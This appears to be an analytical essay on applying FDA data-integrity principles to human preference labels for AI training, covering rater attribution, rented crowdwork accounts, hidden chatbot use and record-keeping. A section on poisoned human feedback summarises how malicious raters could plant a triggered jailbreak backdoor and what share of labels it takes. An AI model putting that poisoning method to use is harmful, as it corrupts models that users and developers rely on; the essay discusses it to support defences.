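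These results are encouraging but provide limited evidence about fraud. Only 12 of the 224 citations in the original letters concerned falsification; most involved departures from the trial plan or poor record-keeping. Many investigators leave the field anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many would have left without a letter. FDA formally disqualified only eight of the investigators. The researchers, who work in FDA's enforcement branch, also point out that an inspection shows conduct at only one point in time. No contract research organisation received one of these letters in the period, so the study cannot show how organisations like GVK or Synapse behave after a sanction.

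More frequent inspection seems to go with better compliance. The Duke economist Emily Cuddy led a study of FDA's foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022. It found that plants followed the rules less closely as the time since their last inspection grew, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. This is only a correlation, and FDA picks plants partly by risk. Still, it fits the idea that managers take more care when they expect a visit.

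The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,065 FDA drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019. About 4,700 plants were subject to inspection. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) attributes much of the shortfall to staffing. FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool between late 2021 and June 2024 but lost the same number.

The value of unannounced inspections is hard to establish. FDA has almost always inspected domestic plants unannounced, but it has generally given foreign plants notice, sometimes 12 weeks ahead. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) notes that this may have given firms time to fix problems before the inspection. A firm could also use the time to tidy its records. FDA tried short-notice inspections in India in 2014 and 2015. According to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on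 Agency* (2024), these found significant problems that had otherwise gone unnoticed, but the agency discontinued them.

A better test began in India in March 2022 and later extended to China. FDA plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours or less, and will compare their findings and costs. By May 2024 it had started 142, of which 110 were unannounced, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years. FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing. In May 2025, it announced that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections anyway. It argued in part that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign sites as at domestic ones, even though the foreign sites had advance warning, according to a quotation in the trade magazine 24x7. That difference is a good reason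 to worry about foreign plants, but it does not show how advance notice affects what inspectors find.

Food inspection offers some indirect support. In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, researchers in Finland found that food plants' grades differed between announced and unannounced visits, and recommended more unannounced visits. They could not test the difference statistically but thought it too large to dismiss.

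The findings also depend on the inspector. In a letter to FDA, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) analysed a decade of inspections in India and China by inspectors who had done at least ten in either country. Some found problems on all or almost all of their visits. Two others found none in a combined 24 inspections in India, and one found none in 20 of 23 inspections in China but found problems in almost half of those in the US, according to New India Abroad. The committee suspected large differences in skill and thoroughness. Some inspectors may have visited better plants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Inspections of AI training data would probably vary in the same way, at least until inspectors agreed on what to look for.

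Warning letters are a poor guide to whether falsification is becoming rarer. Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025), in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs and found that 15% raised data integrity concerns, but 60% of those to Indian sites did. The share would change again if it included every warning letter from FDA's drug centre, because only 35% of those in fiscal 2025 concerned manufacturing. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA official*, reports that another 22% went to telehealth platforms over their claims about compounded drugs. None of these percentages is a rate of fraud, since FDA does not inspect plants at random.

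To deter violations, the regulator must also be willing to impose penalties, and FDA has often held back when it feared a drug shortage. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that since 2013 FDA had let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep shipping certain drugs to the United States, more than 150 in all. Workers at one of these factories had manipulated tests to hide glass and other contaminants in injectable drugs, according to the Online Journalism Awards. In late 2022, FDA banned imports from a Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India, but initially exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. Inspectors later found that equipment there was still dirty and injectable drugs still contained impurities.

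ProPublica reports that FDA did not regularly test the exempted drugs. Its reporters found more than 600 complaints in the agency's files about exempted drugs from three factories. A complaint does not prove that a drug caused harm, but without regular testing, FDA had little basis for ruling harm out.

The fear of shortages may be exaggerated. Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025) found that unfavourable inspection outcomes preceded fewer shortages, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from Wang's business school. This runs contrary to the common belief, encouraged by a 2016 GAO report, that citing factories for violations leads to shortages. One plausible reason for the finding is that a bad result forces a firm to repair problems that would eventually have stopped production. But FDA's exemptions may have prevented some shortages, in which case the finding would not rule out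 shortages caused by strict enforcement.

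## Attributable: who made each judgment

Drug firms must be able to tie each change in a record to a specific person, which is why FDA objects to shared logins. If four analysts sign in as "lab1", the audit trail can show when someone changed a result but not who changed it. Staff may share an account to read records, but not to do the required second-person review, because the reviewer must be identifiable too.

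A laboratory can usually meet this rule by giving a few dozen people their own logins. An AI developer that buys preference labels from a data vendor may know the raters only by account number, and a unique login is weaker evidence of who made a judgment than it is in a laboratory. Someone other than the account's owner may be using it, and whoever is using it may not have made the choices they submit.

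| The label came from | Evidence for this | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A particular account | A unique login and a timestamp | The owner rents the account to someone else |
| A particular person | An identity check at the start of the session | The person asks a chatbot which response to pick |
| That person's own judgment | A written reason, a live check or a recording of the session | The person writes a plausible reason for a choice they did not believe in |

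Developers who collect preference data are paying for people's judgments, so it matters more who made each one than it does in a drug laboratory, where a second analyst can repeat the test.

### OpenAI's contractors

Hundreds of contractors read and rate ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI under the name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the work based on leaked documents. A rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. The summary and critique help with attribution because they give a reviewer more to examine than a choice alone.

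Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to another internal document. Outside companies hire many of them. One of these companies, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day across all its work, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about $133 a day each.

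Contractors on these projects may not use AI to do the work. Cox interviewed three contractors about the projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. These anonymous accounts are consistent with one another and with the written rules, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate of AI use.

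Other contractors review the raters' work. Their instructions are to look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for translation. The ban on detectors seems sensible. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports that the detector GPTZero caught six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

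Reviewers also may not tell raters the reason for suspecting them, since that would teach raters what to hide. Reviewers could still record it where an auditor can read it, as drug firms must when they set aside a test result. A wrongly dismissed rater would want that record too.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Removing people does not fix the labels they have already made, which may be in several datasets, and Mercor's statement did not cover those labels. Under FDA guidance, a drug firm that suspects falsification must investigate fully, including the cause and the effect on the product. A developer could do the same only if every label still carried a code for the rater who made it. Probably the best practical argument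 for attribution is that it lets a developer find and withdraw one person's work without throwing out everyone else's.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and otherwise paid no attention and chose at random. A perfect attribution record would not reveal this by itself, because the right person used the right account and made the choice unaided. But the record would let the developer compare that person's labels with other raters' labels on the same prompts. Consistent reversals would stand out, although a rater with sincere but unusual opinions could look similar.

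### Rented and sold accounts

Some account owners do none of the rating themselves. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies. Outlier, which belongs to the data vendor Scale AI, pays workers the going rate in their country, so an account registered in Canada or Italy earns far more than one registered in India. People in poorer countries buy these higher-paying accounts, or work under the owner's name and split the pay.

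The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered a worker 40% of the account's earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One said the Canadian owner of another account paid him 50%. Another sent images of work he had done on an Italian account. One man who claimed to manage a team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and said he could not work out how it had spotted them.

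People in this market also cheat each other, so their claims deserve some skepticism. A seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded $50 more and never handed over an account. A broker who boasted of ten false accounts a day began opening one in a reporter's name, but the reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so the experiment does not show whether the account would have passed. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that the fraud is real and that Outlier catches some of it.

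Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who sign up do the work themselves. *AI training is booming*, from the news aggregator Briefly, reports that investigators identified at least 100 Facebook groups trading in such accounts and that Facebook took down about 40 of them.

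When a worker rents someone else's account, the log might contain a unique login, a verified identity document and a plausible location, all belonging to an owner who never saw the prompts. If the labels turn out to be bad, the vendor bans the owner and the worker moves to another account. It may be worse when one person uses 40 accounts, because a developer that treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality could count that person's opinion as 40 independent ones. Comparing work across accounts might reveal this, much as FDA reviewers spotted blood results that were too alike.

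### How often people hand the work to a chatbot

The first measurements of AI use by crowdworkers date from 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of the 46 summaries were written with AI. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reported a figure of about a third for 168 workers on the research platform Prolific. Both studies used a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which would push the estimates up.

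More recent figures vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, either for copying questions out and pasting text in or for admitting they had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or were the same person.

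These people were answering a survey for $1.25, so the figures are weak evidence of how often contracted raters use AI. The groups were also small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Still, the gap between the platforms is large enough to suggest that a developer should ask how a vendor recruits and screens people before relying on any general estimate. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect such data and found that 60% of those with more than five years' experience had seen participants use AI.

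Evidence about labelling work itself is more limited. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports that workers in Brazil who classified content for Meta through the vendor Appen often used ChatGPT for help, and attributes this to pressure and inadequate guidelines.

The usual countermeasures have mixed results:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group of 50 on Prolific who had received this request, against four of 50 without it. The difference is too small to prove much, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% ignored such a request.
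- **Looking for fast work.** Suspected AI users in the drone survey took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. That difference could be chance, but it gives no support to the idea, found in the OpenAI project's instructions, that speed is a sign of AI.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

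AI use is harder to detect in preference labels than in written survey answers. The best evidence in the drone survey was pasted text, but a rater comparing two responses can read a chatbot's verdict in another window and click, without pasting anything. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether their suspected AI users had answered the multiple-choice questions with AI or just clicked carelessly. A compulsory written critique, as in Project Lily, can reveal AI use, but only if the rater also uses the chatbot for the critique.

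### A chatbot's choice under a worker's name

Suppose worker A signs in to her own account, passes a face check and opens a prompt about a medicine. She photographs both responses, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks the one it recommends. The log correctly records her name, the time (10:14) and her click on Response 1. But the developer then trains on the chatbot's preference as if it were a human's.

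The fault in worker A's label is that the record lists the wrong author, not that a machine was involved. PIC/S's definition of "attributable" covers computer systems as well as people, so the label would have been attributable if the log had listed the chatbot, its version and the question it received. Developers openly collect labels from models in this way.

A developer pays people to rate responses because it wants a check that does not depend on models. A worker who lets a chatbot choose does not provide that check, even if the chatbot chooses well and reads more carefully than a tired person at the end of a shift. If worker A consulted ChatGPT while rating ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI would be paying her for its own model's preferences. A developer that wants a model's opinion can get it directly, for less money, and can choose the model.

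Hidden AI use can also do more damage than random clicking, because people who ask the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Say that 60% of careful raters would prefer Response 1, and that a fifth of the raters are not doing their own work. If that fifth click at random, the expected share for Response 1 is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

and Response 1 still wins. If they all consult a chatbot that favours Response 2, the share is

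0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

and Response 1 loses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the true gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Random clicking shrinks it to 0.32. The chatbot turns it into −0.08, so the reward model learns to prefer the response that most people liked less. Collecting more labels from the same pool does not help.

Different chatbots give overlapping answers, although the answers also differ and raters would not all use the same chatbot. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, and 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, including six who picked Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. The two groups also gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions.

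Some uses of AI leave the judgment with the rater. A rater who looks up the correct dose before deciding which response is better has arguably done the job properly. Neither the drone survey nor a reviewer looking for odd punctuation could distinguish people who polished their own sentences from people who let a chatbot write everything. A workable rule would list the permitted tools and have raters record when they used one. An outright ban enforced by dismissal is simpler, but it gives raters a strong reason to lie. On Prolific, every participant denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise, even though they were promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

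### How few malicious labels it takes

Besides weakening a preference, coordinated saboteurs could give a model a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated malicious raters who tried to do this.

| Share of labels that were malicious | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | With the trigger present, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 75% to 44% |
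| 4% | Accuracy with the trigger fell to about 30% |
| About 5% | The backdoor survived reinforcement learning and reached the finished language model |

Without the trigger, the reward model scored as well as before, even when a tenth of its data was malicious. A developer running ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong. This is good evidence for the premise that tests of the finished model can miss corrupt data.

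The finished model was harder to corrupt than the reward model, but poisoning less than 5% of the data was enough when the attack covered a narrow topic or the model trained for longer on the same data. The largest models in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for a frontier model. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that raters write their own prompts. Raters on Project Lily receive prompts from real users, which gives a saboteur less control.

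Even shares this small can require many people acting together. On a project with 10,000 equally productive raters, one person supplies 0.01% of the labels, so reaching 0.5% would take 50 people and 5% would take 500. The lone saboteur who spoke to 404 Media doubted that their choices made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and was probably right.

Rented accounts change that calculation. The man with 40 blocked accounts would have controlled 0.4% of such a project. Nothing suggests that he wanted anything except the pay, but someone with worse intentions could use the same market. Checking that a different real person owns and uses each account would make such an attack much more expensive, even if the developer never learned whether each rater was thinking for themselves.

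### Surveillance, pay and coded identities

Stronger attribution means watching people more closely, and some vendors may already be going too far. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its treatment of workers on Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record data including keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be replayed as a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, and the complaints allege that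 these checks recur without explanation.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that no regulator has established wrongdoing and that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Agreement may not mean much when the alternative is no work. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes real-time monitoring of keystrokes and errors across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where many data workers lack written terms of employment.

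Each kind of tracking should be judged separately. A face check helps to show that the owner is using the account. Keystroke recording gives some evidence that the person did the work unaided. Xu and Malkin recommend it for surveys, and they told their own participants about it beforehand. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that the complaints also allege that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. It is hard to see how those would help attribute a label. A vendor could reasonably check faces at unpredictable times and record a small sample of sessions, with notice. Recording everyone all the time is much harder to justify, particularly since a replay of worker A's session would show only a pause and a click.

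Another objection is that raters take shortcuts because vendors' pay and time limits discourage honest work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks, and 26% waited more than eight hours a week. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.76 an hour (435/37). More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union helped run the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer, but the problem would remain unless the numbers were badly wrong.

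Drug regulation supports the workers on this point. FDA rules require staff to have the education, training and experience to do their assigned tasks, so a drug firm that regularly gave people work they had not trained for would itself be in breach. The FDA also tells firms in its guidance to look for the root cause of a data problem, which is often not a dishonest employee. For preference data, this means storing the time limit, training and pay terms alongside the rater's code. If suspicious labels cluster on tasks with a three-minute limit, the developer should change the limit before dismissing anyone.

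Coded identities would deal with part of the privacy problem. In a clinical trial, each patient appears in the data under a code, and the clinic keeps the list that links codes to names. A data vendor could do the same for raters by verifying each one once, issuing a permanent code and storing the list separately. The developer would see only the code, which is enough to compare a rater's labels with those of others or to withdraw all of that rater's labels. An inspector with good reason could ask the vendor to identify the person, and nobody would need to publish a name.

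The comparison is slightly generous, because trial codes protect patients, while a rater's role is closer to that of the laboratory analyst, who signs as a named person. But FDA asks firms that use electronic signatures to be able to identify who signed, and a code with a well-kept key would allow that. Codes are weaker in another respect, because they limit who sees the information but not how much the vendor collects, so noyb's complaints would be almost as strong if Scale AI replaced every name with a number.

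A vendor that invents raters can also invent codes for them, so an inspector would have to trace a sample of codes to real people, through payment records or short conversations about the work. One vendor's codes would not identify raters to another, so someone dismissed for selling an account could start again elsewhere under a new code. A register shared by all vendors would prevent this but also act as an industry blacklist. That harm seems too great while reviewers still identify AI use from punctuation and pace.

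## Legible, contemporaneous and original: the first record of a preference

A developer that knows who made each judgment still needs a record of what that person was judging. The drug rules require this record to be legible, contemporaneous and original. The original is the first capture of the information. In a laboratory, an instrument usually makes that capture, but for a preference label it is less obvious what counts as the first one.

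### Why a printout may not be the original

FDA distinguishes static from dynamic records. A static record is fixed, like a sheet of paper or an image. A dynamic record lets the user work with its content, such as by redrawing the baseline under a chromatography peak or changing a formula in a spreadsheet.

FDA gives the example of an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the infrared light they absorb. The instrument stores a spectrum that an analyst can reprocess, but a printout shows only one fixed view, which may leave out the part that reveals a contaminant. A firm that keeps only the printout has not kept the original. A printout from a laboratory balance can be the original if it is the first record the balance makes. Firms may keep a true copy instead of an original, but the copy must preserve the content, meaning and metadata, and a copy of a dynamic record, such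 as the stored spectrum, must stay dynamic.

A preference exists only in the rater's mind, so no instrument can capture it directly. The closest case in FDA's guidance is probably a petri dish, where an analyst counts the bacterial colonies and writes down the number at the time, and a second person reviews the written record. Likewise, the original of a preference label is the first stored account of what the rater saw on screen and did. A developer can keep the screen's contents much longer than a laboratory can keep a dish, and can show them to someone else for a fresh judgment. That makes the full account a dynamic record, while a line in a training file that gives only the winner and the loser is more like a printout.

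### One record, field by field

Suppose a rater compares two answers, X and Y, to a question about a medicine. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", with any earlier turns | Nobody can judge the answers again |
| Both responses | Full text of X and Y, formatted as the rater saw them | "Better" has nothing to refer to |
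| Order shown | X on the left, Y on the right | A habit of picking one side looks like a preference |
| Model versions | The exact model and settings behind each answer | Nobody can tell whether the label reflects models still in use |
| Instructions | Version 3 of the guidelines, version 8 of the screen | The label could mean "more helpful", "safer" or even "worse" |
| Rater code | R-2087 | The developer cannot withdraw one person's work |
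| Time taken | Opened 10:12:35, submitted 10:14:05 | A five-second click looks like a careful reading |
| Choice | X | There is no label |
| Strength | Slightly better | A near-tie counts as much as an obvious win |
| Reason given | "Warns about the interaction" | A reviewer cannot spot a slip of the mouse |
| Later edits | None | A correction looks like the first judgment |

If the record contains only "X beats Y", a reader may assume X is a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. For example, both answers to a question about ibuprofen could be wrong.

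Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training, although it can be useful. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked raters to grade each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). They then multiplied each pair's training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by that grade, m:

loss = −m × ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

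A "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, and the reward model's score on a standard test rose from 91.5 to 92.7 out of 100. Another way of using the same grades brought no gain, so the benefit depends on the method. A developer that had deleted the grades could not have tried either method.

The same dataset shows why legibility still matters when every character is readable. Grades run from −3 to 3, but raters who thought neither response was valid entered the code −100. Someone who did not know this and averaged it with two grades of 2 would get −32.

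### Why a label needs its instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper, shows how a label's meaning can depend on its instructions. Crowdworkers had two tasks. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. About 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons came from red-teaming. If a copy of the raw choices did not record which task each came from, more than a quarter of its labels would teach a model to prefer the worse response.

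Outsiders can easily misread such data. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-read part of Anthropic's published dataset to find out why its labels were unreliable. In one example, a user asks how to rob a neighbour's house and both responses give advice. Yeh and colleagues argue that raters had to choose at random in such cases because they had no "both are bad" option. But if the pair came from red-teaming, as its subject suggests, Anthropic had told the rater to pick the more harmful response, and the choice may have been careful. A reader who has only the two responses cannot tell whether the rater chose carefully or at random.

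Instructions can also change partway through a single purchase. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow down the goals and methods. Each label therefore needs its own version number, because a single number for the whole dataset would hide those changes.

### What public datasets keep

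Anthropic's published data pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred one, but Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference and treated the rest as equal. That may be reasonable for training, but it makes the data an incomplete record of the raters' judgments.

Newer datasets keep more information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia collected over 40,000 comparisons, each from three to five raters, who graded their preference and explained it in 10 to 50 words. It also published the guidelines and named the vendors. The names were useful because Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts, while those from another vendor, Translated, hedged more. Different training might explain this, but Translated's raters also had different prompts, which may have been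 easier.

PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, records the most about its raters. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how PRISM's 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a detailed survey and wrote a short "constitution" for how AI should behave. They then rated responses on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The supplement to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) includes the consent form, pictures of the interface and codebooks explaining the variables. *PRISM-X* could reuse the data to study personalised models, which few other datasets were detailed enough to support.

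These research releases give little information about what goes into commercial models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid publication, which may be part of the reason.

### How much order, wording and time matter

This detail matters because people's choices depend on the circumstances, although the size of the effects varies widely.

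In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour what they read last. If the records included the response order and model versions, an analyst could tell these explanations apart by comparing pairs from the same two models in both orders.

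Models that judge responses can have the same problem. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) showed pairs to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, then swapped the order. The largest picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 models it tested, but some models now in use still have it. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed when the order was swapped. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one.

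Some researchers save money by taking a model judge's verdict from the probabilities for its first word instead of letting it finish its answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked at 924 pairs of responses where the judge would not naturally have begun with a verdict. Swapping the order of the responses flipped 89.7% of the first-word verdicts but 47.5% of those from finished answers. Developers also can't reliably recreate a lost verdict by running the judge again, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that some verdicts change between runs even with every setting fixed.

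Screen design can change labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. People who saw the questions about hate speech and offensive language on the same screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language marked 33.5%. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. These labels were for single tweets, so the effect on preference comparisons could be larger or smaller.

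Rewording the question can also change how people compare options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes in a simple driving game. Changing only the wording of the question brought their choices closer to the standard the researchers wanted, but the effect was significant only in some settings.

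The same person may also choose differently on another day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They agreed with their first choice 74% of the time where they had said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With so few cases that gap could be chance, but it led the researchers to train and test their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. They could do so because they had kept a record of how strong each preference was.

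Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found this extreme case by looking for disagreement. Another dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, is a better guide to how common the problem is. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or time data needed to check for this. Time data would also help test the suggestion in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that labels drift as a rater's state changes during the work.

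### When a reviewer corrects a label a week later

Suppose a reviewer opens the ibuprofen record after a week and thinks Y was the better answer. There are several possible reasons:

- **The rater slipped.** The written reason praises something that only Y says, but the rater clicked on X. This is a real correction, and the record contains the evidence for it.
- **The reviewer disagrees.** The reviewer has made a second judgment, which should go in as a separate label under the reviewer's own code.
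- **The instructions have changed.** Version 4 might tell raters to prefer shorter answers. X was then right under version 3 and Y is right now.

Clear mistakes may be the rarest cause of unreliable preference labels. Where Yeh and colleagues found that their own annotators disagreed, they attributed only 2% of the unreliability to clear mistakes in the original labels, and nearly all the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds. Asking the original rater to decide would not settle the matter, because people often changed their choices within three days.

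In each case the developer should leave the first click in place and add an entry with the reviewer's code, the time, the reason and the version of the instructions. A laboratory must similarly keep its first result when it redraws a baseline. If the developer overwrote X with Y, the file would falsely show that R-2087 chose Y at 10:14. The developer can still train on Y, as long as it records which entry it used.

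### When a thumbs-up gets a new purpose

Suppose a chatbot user presses thumbs-up under an answer about ibuprofen, and two years later the developer wants examples of honest medical advice. The recorded click is original and contemporaneous, but the user had no other answer to compare and no instructions to follow, and may have been rewarding a friendly tone rather than honesty.

The click is still good evidence that the user liked something about the answer, and some training methods can use such one-sided signals. But it is poor evidence of honesty, much as a well-run stability test at 25°C is poor evidence about a warehouse at 35°C. This is a quality failure, which the developer could measure by having raters check a sample of the answers for honesty. It would become an integrity failure if the developer paired the answer with another that the user never saw and recorded the pair as a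 human comparison.

People may also answer differently when they know they are training a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they wanted it to learn. A record of a thumbs-up should therefore include what the user had been told about how the company would use the rating.

### Privacy and deletion

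Keeping full records can conflict with people's privacy. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and it discourages firms from keeping that data longer than they need it. A prompt about blood pressure tablets is health information, and the user's name may appear a few lines earlier.

The conflict between complete records and privacy is getting worse as chatbots start to remember their users. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, one response in each pair drew on nine entries from the participant's own profile. An auditor would also need those entries to reconstruct the comparison. The researchers reduced the privacy risk by removing identifying details, asking participants to leave out sensitive information and never uploading anyone's full chat history. They still kept enough data to repeat the test three days later.

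The drug rules require firms to keep records only for a set period. A developer could set a long period for prompts that paid raters wrote and a much shorter one for real conversations. When a user asks for deletion, the developer could erase the text and leave a note of the record's number, the date and the datasets that had contained it. Nobody could then check the label against the responses, so the developer should also drop the label from future training.

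This compromise may delete the conversations an investigator most needs, and deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. For prompts and responses from real users, the privacy objection is strong enough to justify losing some evidence. But the order in which responses were shown, the strength of a preference and the version of the instructions reveal almost nothing about anyone, so privacy is no reason to discard them.

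## Accurate: what makes a preference label correct

A preference label may have no true value to check it against, unlike an assay result, which a second laboratory can check because a tablet contains a definite amount of its drug. If a rater prefers a brief answer about ibuprofen to a thorough one, nobody can prove the rater wrong by measuring the two answers.

### Faithful, considered and right

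Someone who calls a preference label accurate could mean any of three things:

| Sense | What it requires | How a label could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The file shows what the rater chose | A software error swaps the two responses |
| Considered | The rater would choose the same way after careful thought | The rater is tired and picks the tidier layout |
| Right | The chosen response really is better | The rater thinks hard and still prefers an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction |

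A label is faithful if it records what the rater chose, even if the rater clicked at random. Logins, timestamps and audit trails can establish that choice, so a developer that follows ALCOA can ensure faithfulness but not the other two.

In a laboratory, honest recording does more to make data accurate because staff calibrate the instruments against known standards. A developer can similarly check raters by including a few comparisons with an obvious answer. This catches raters who are not reading, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who pass such attention checks still give inconsistent ratings elsewhere.

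Woollen also uses "accurate" to mean conforming to a written standard, which a reviewer can check. If the instructions tell raters to prefer the answer that warns about drug interactions, the reviewer can see whether a label follows them.

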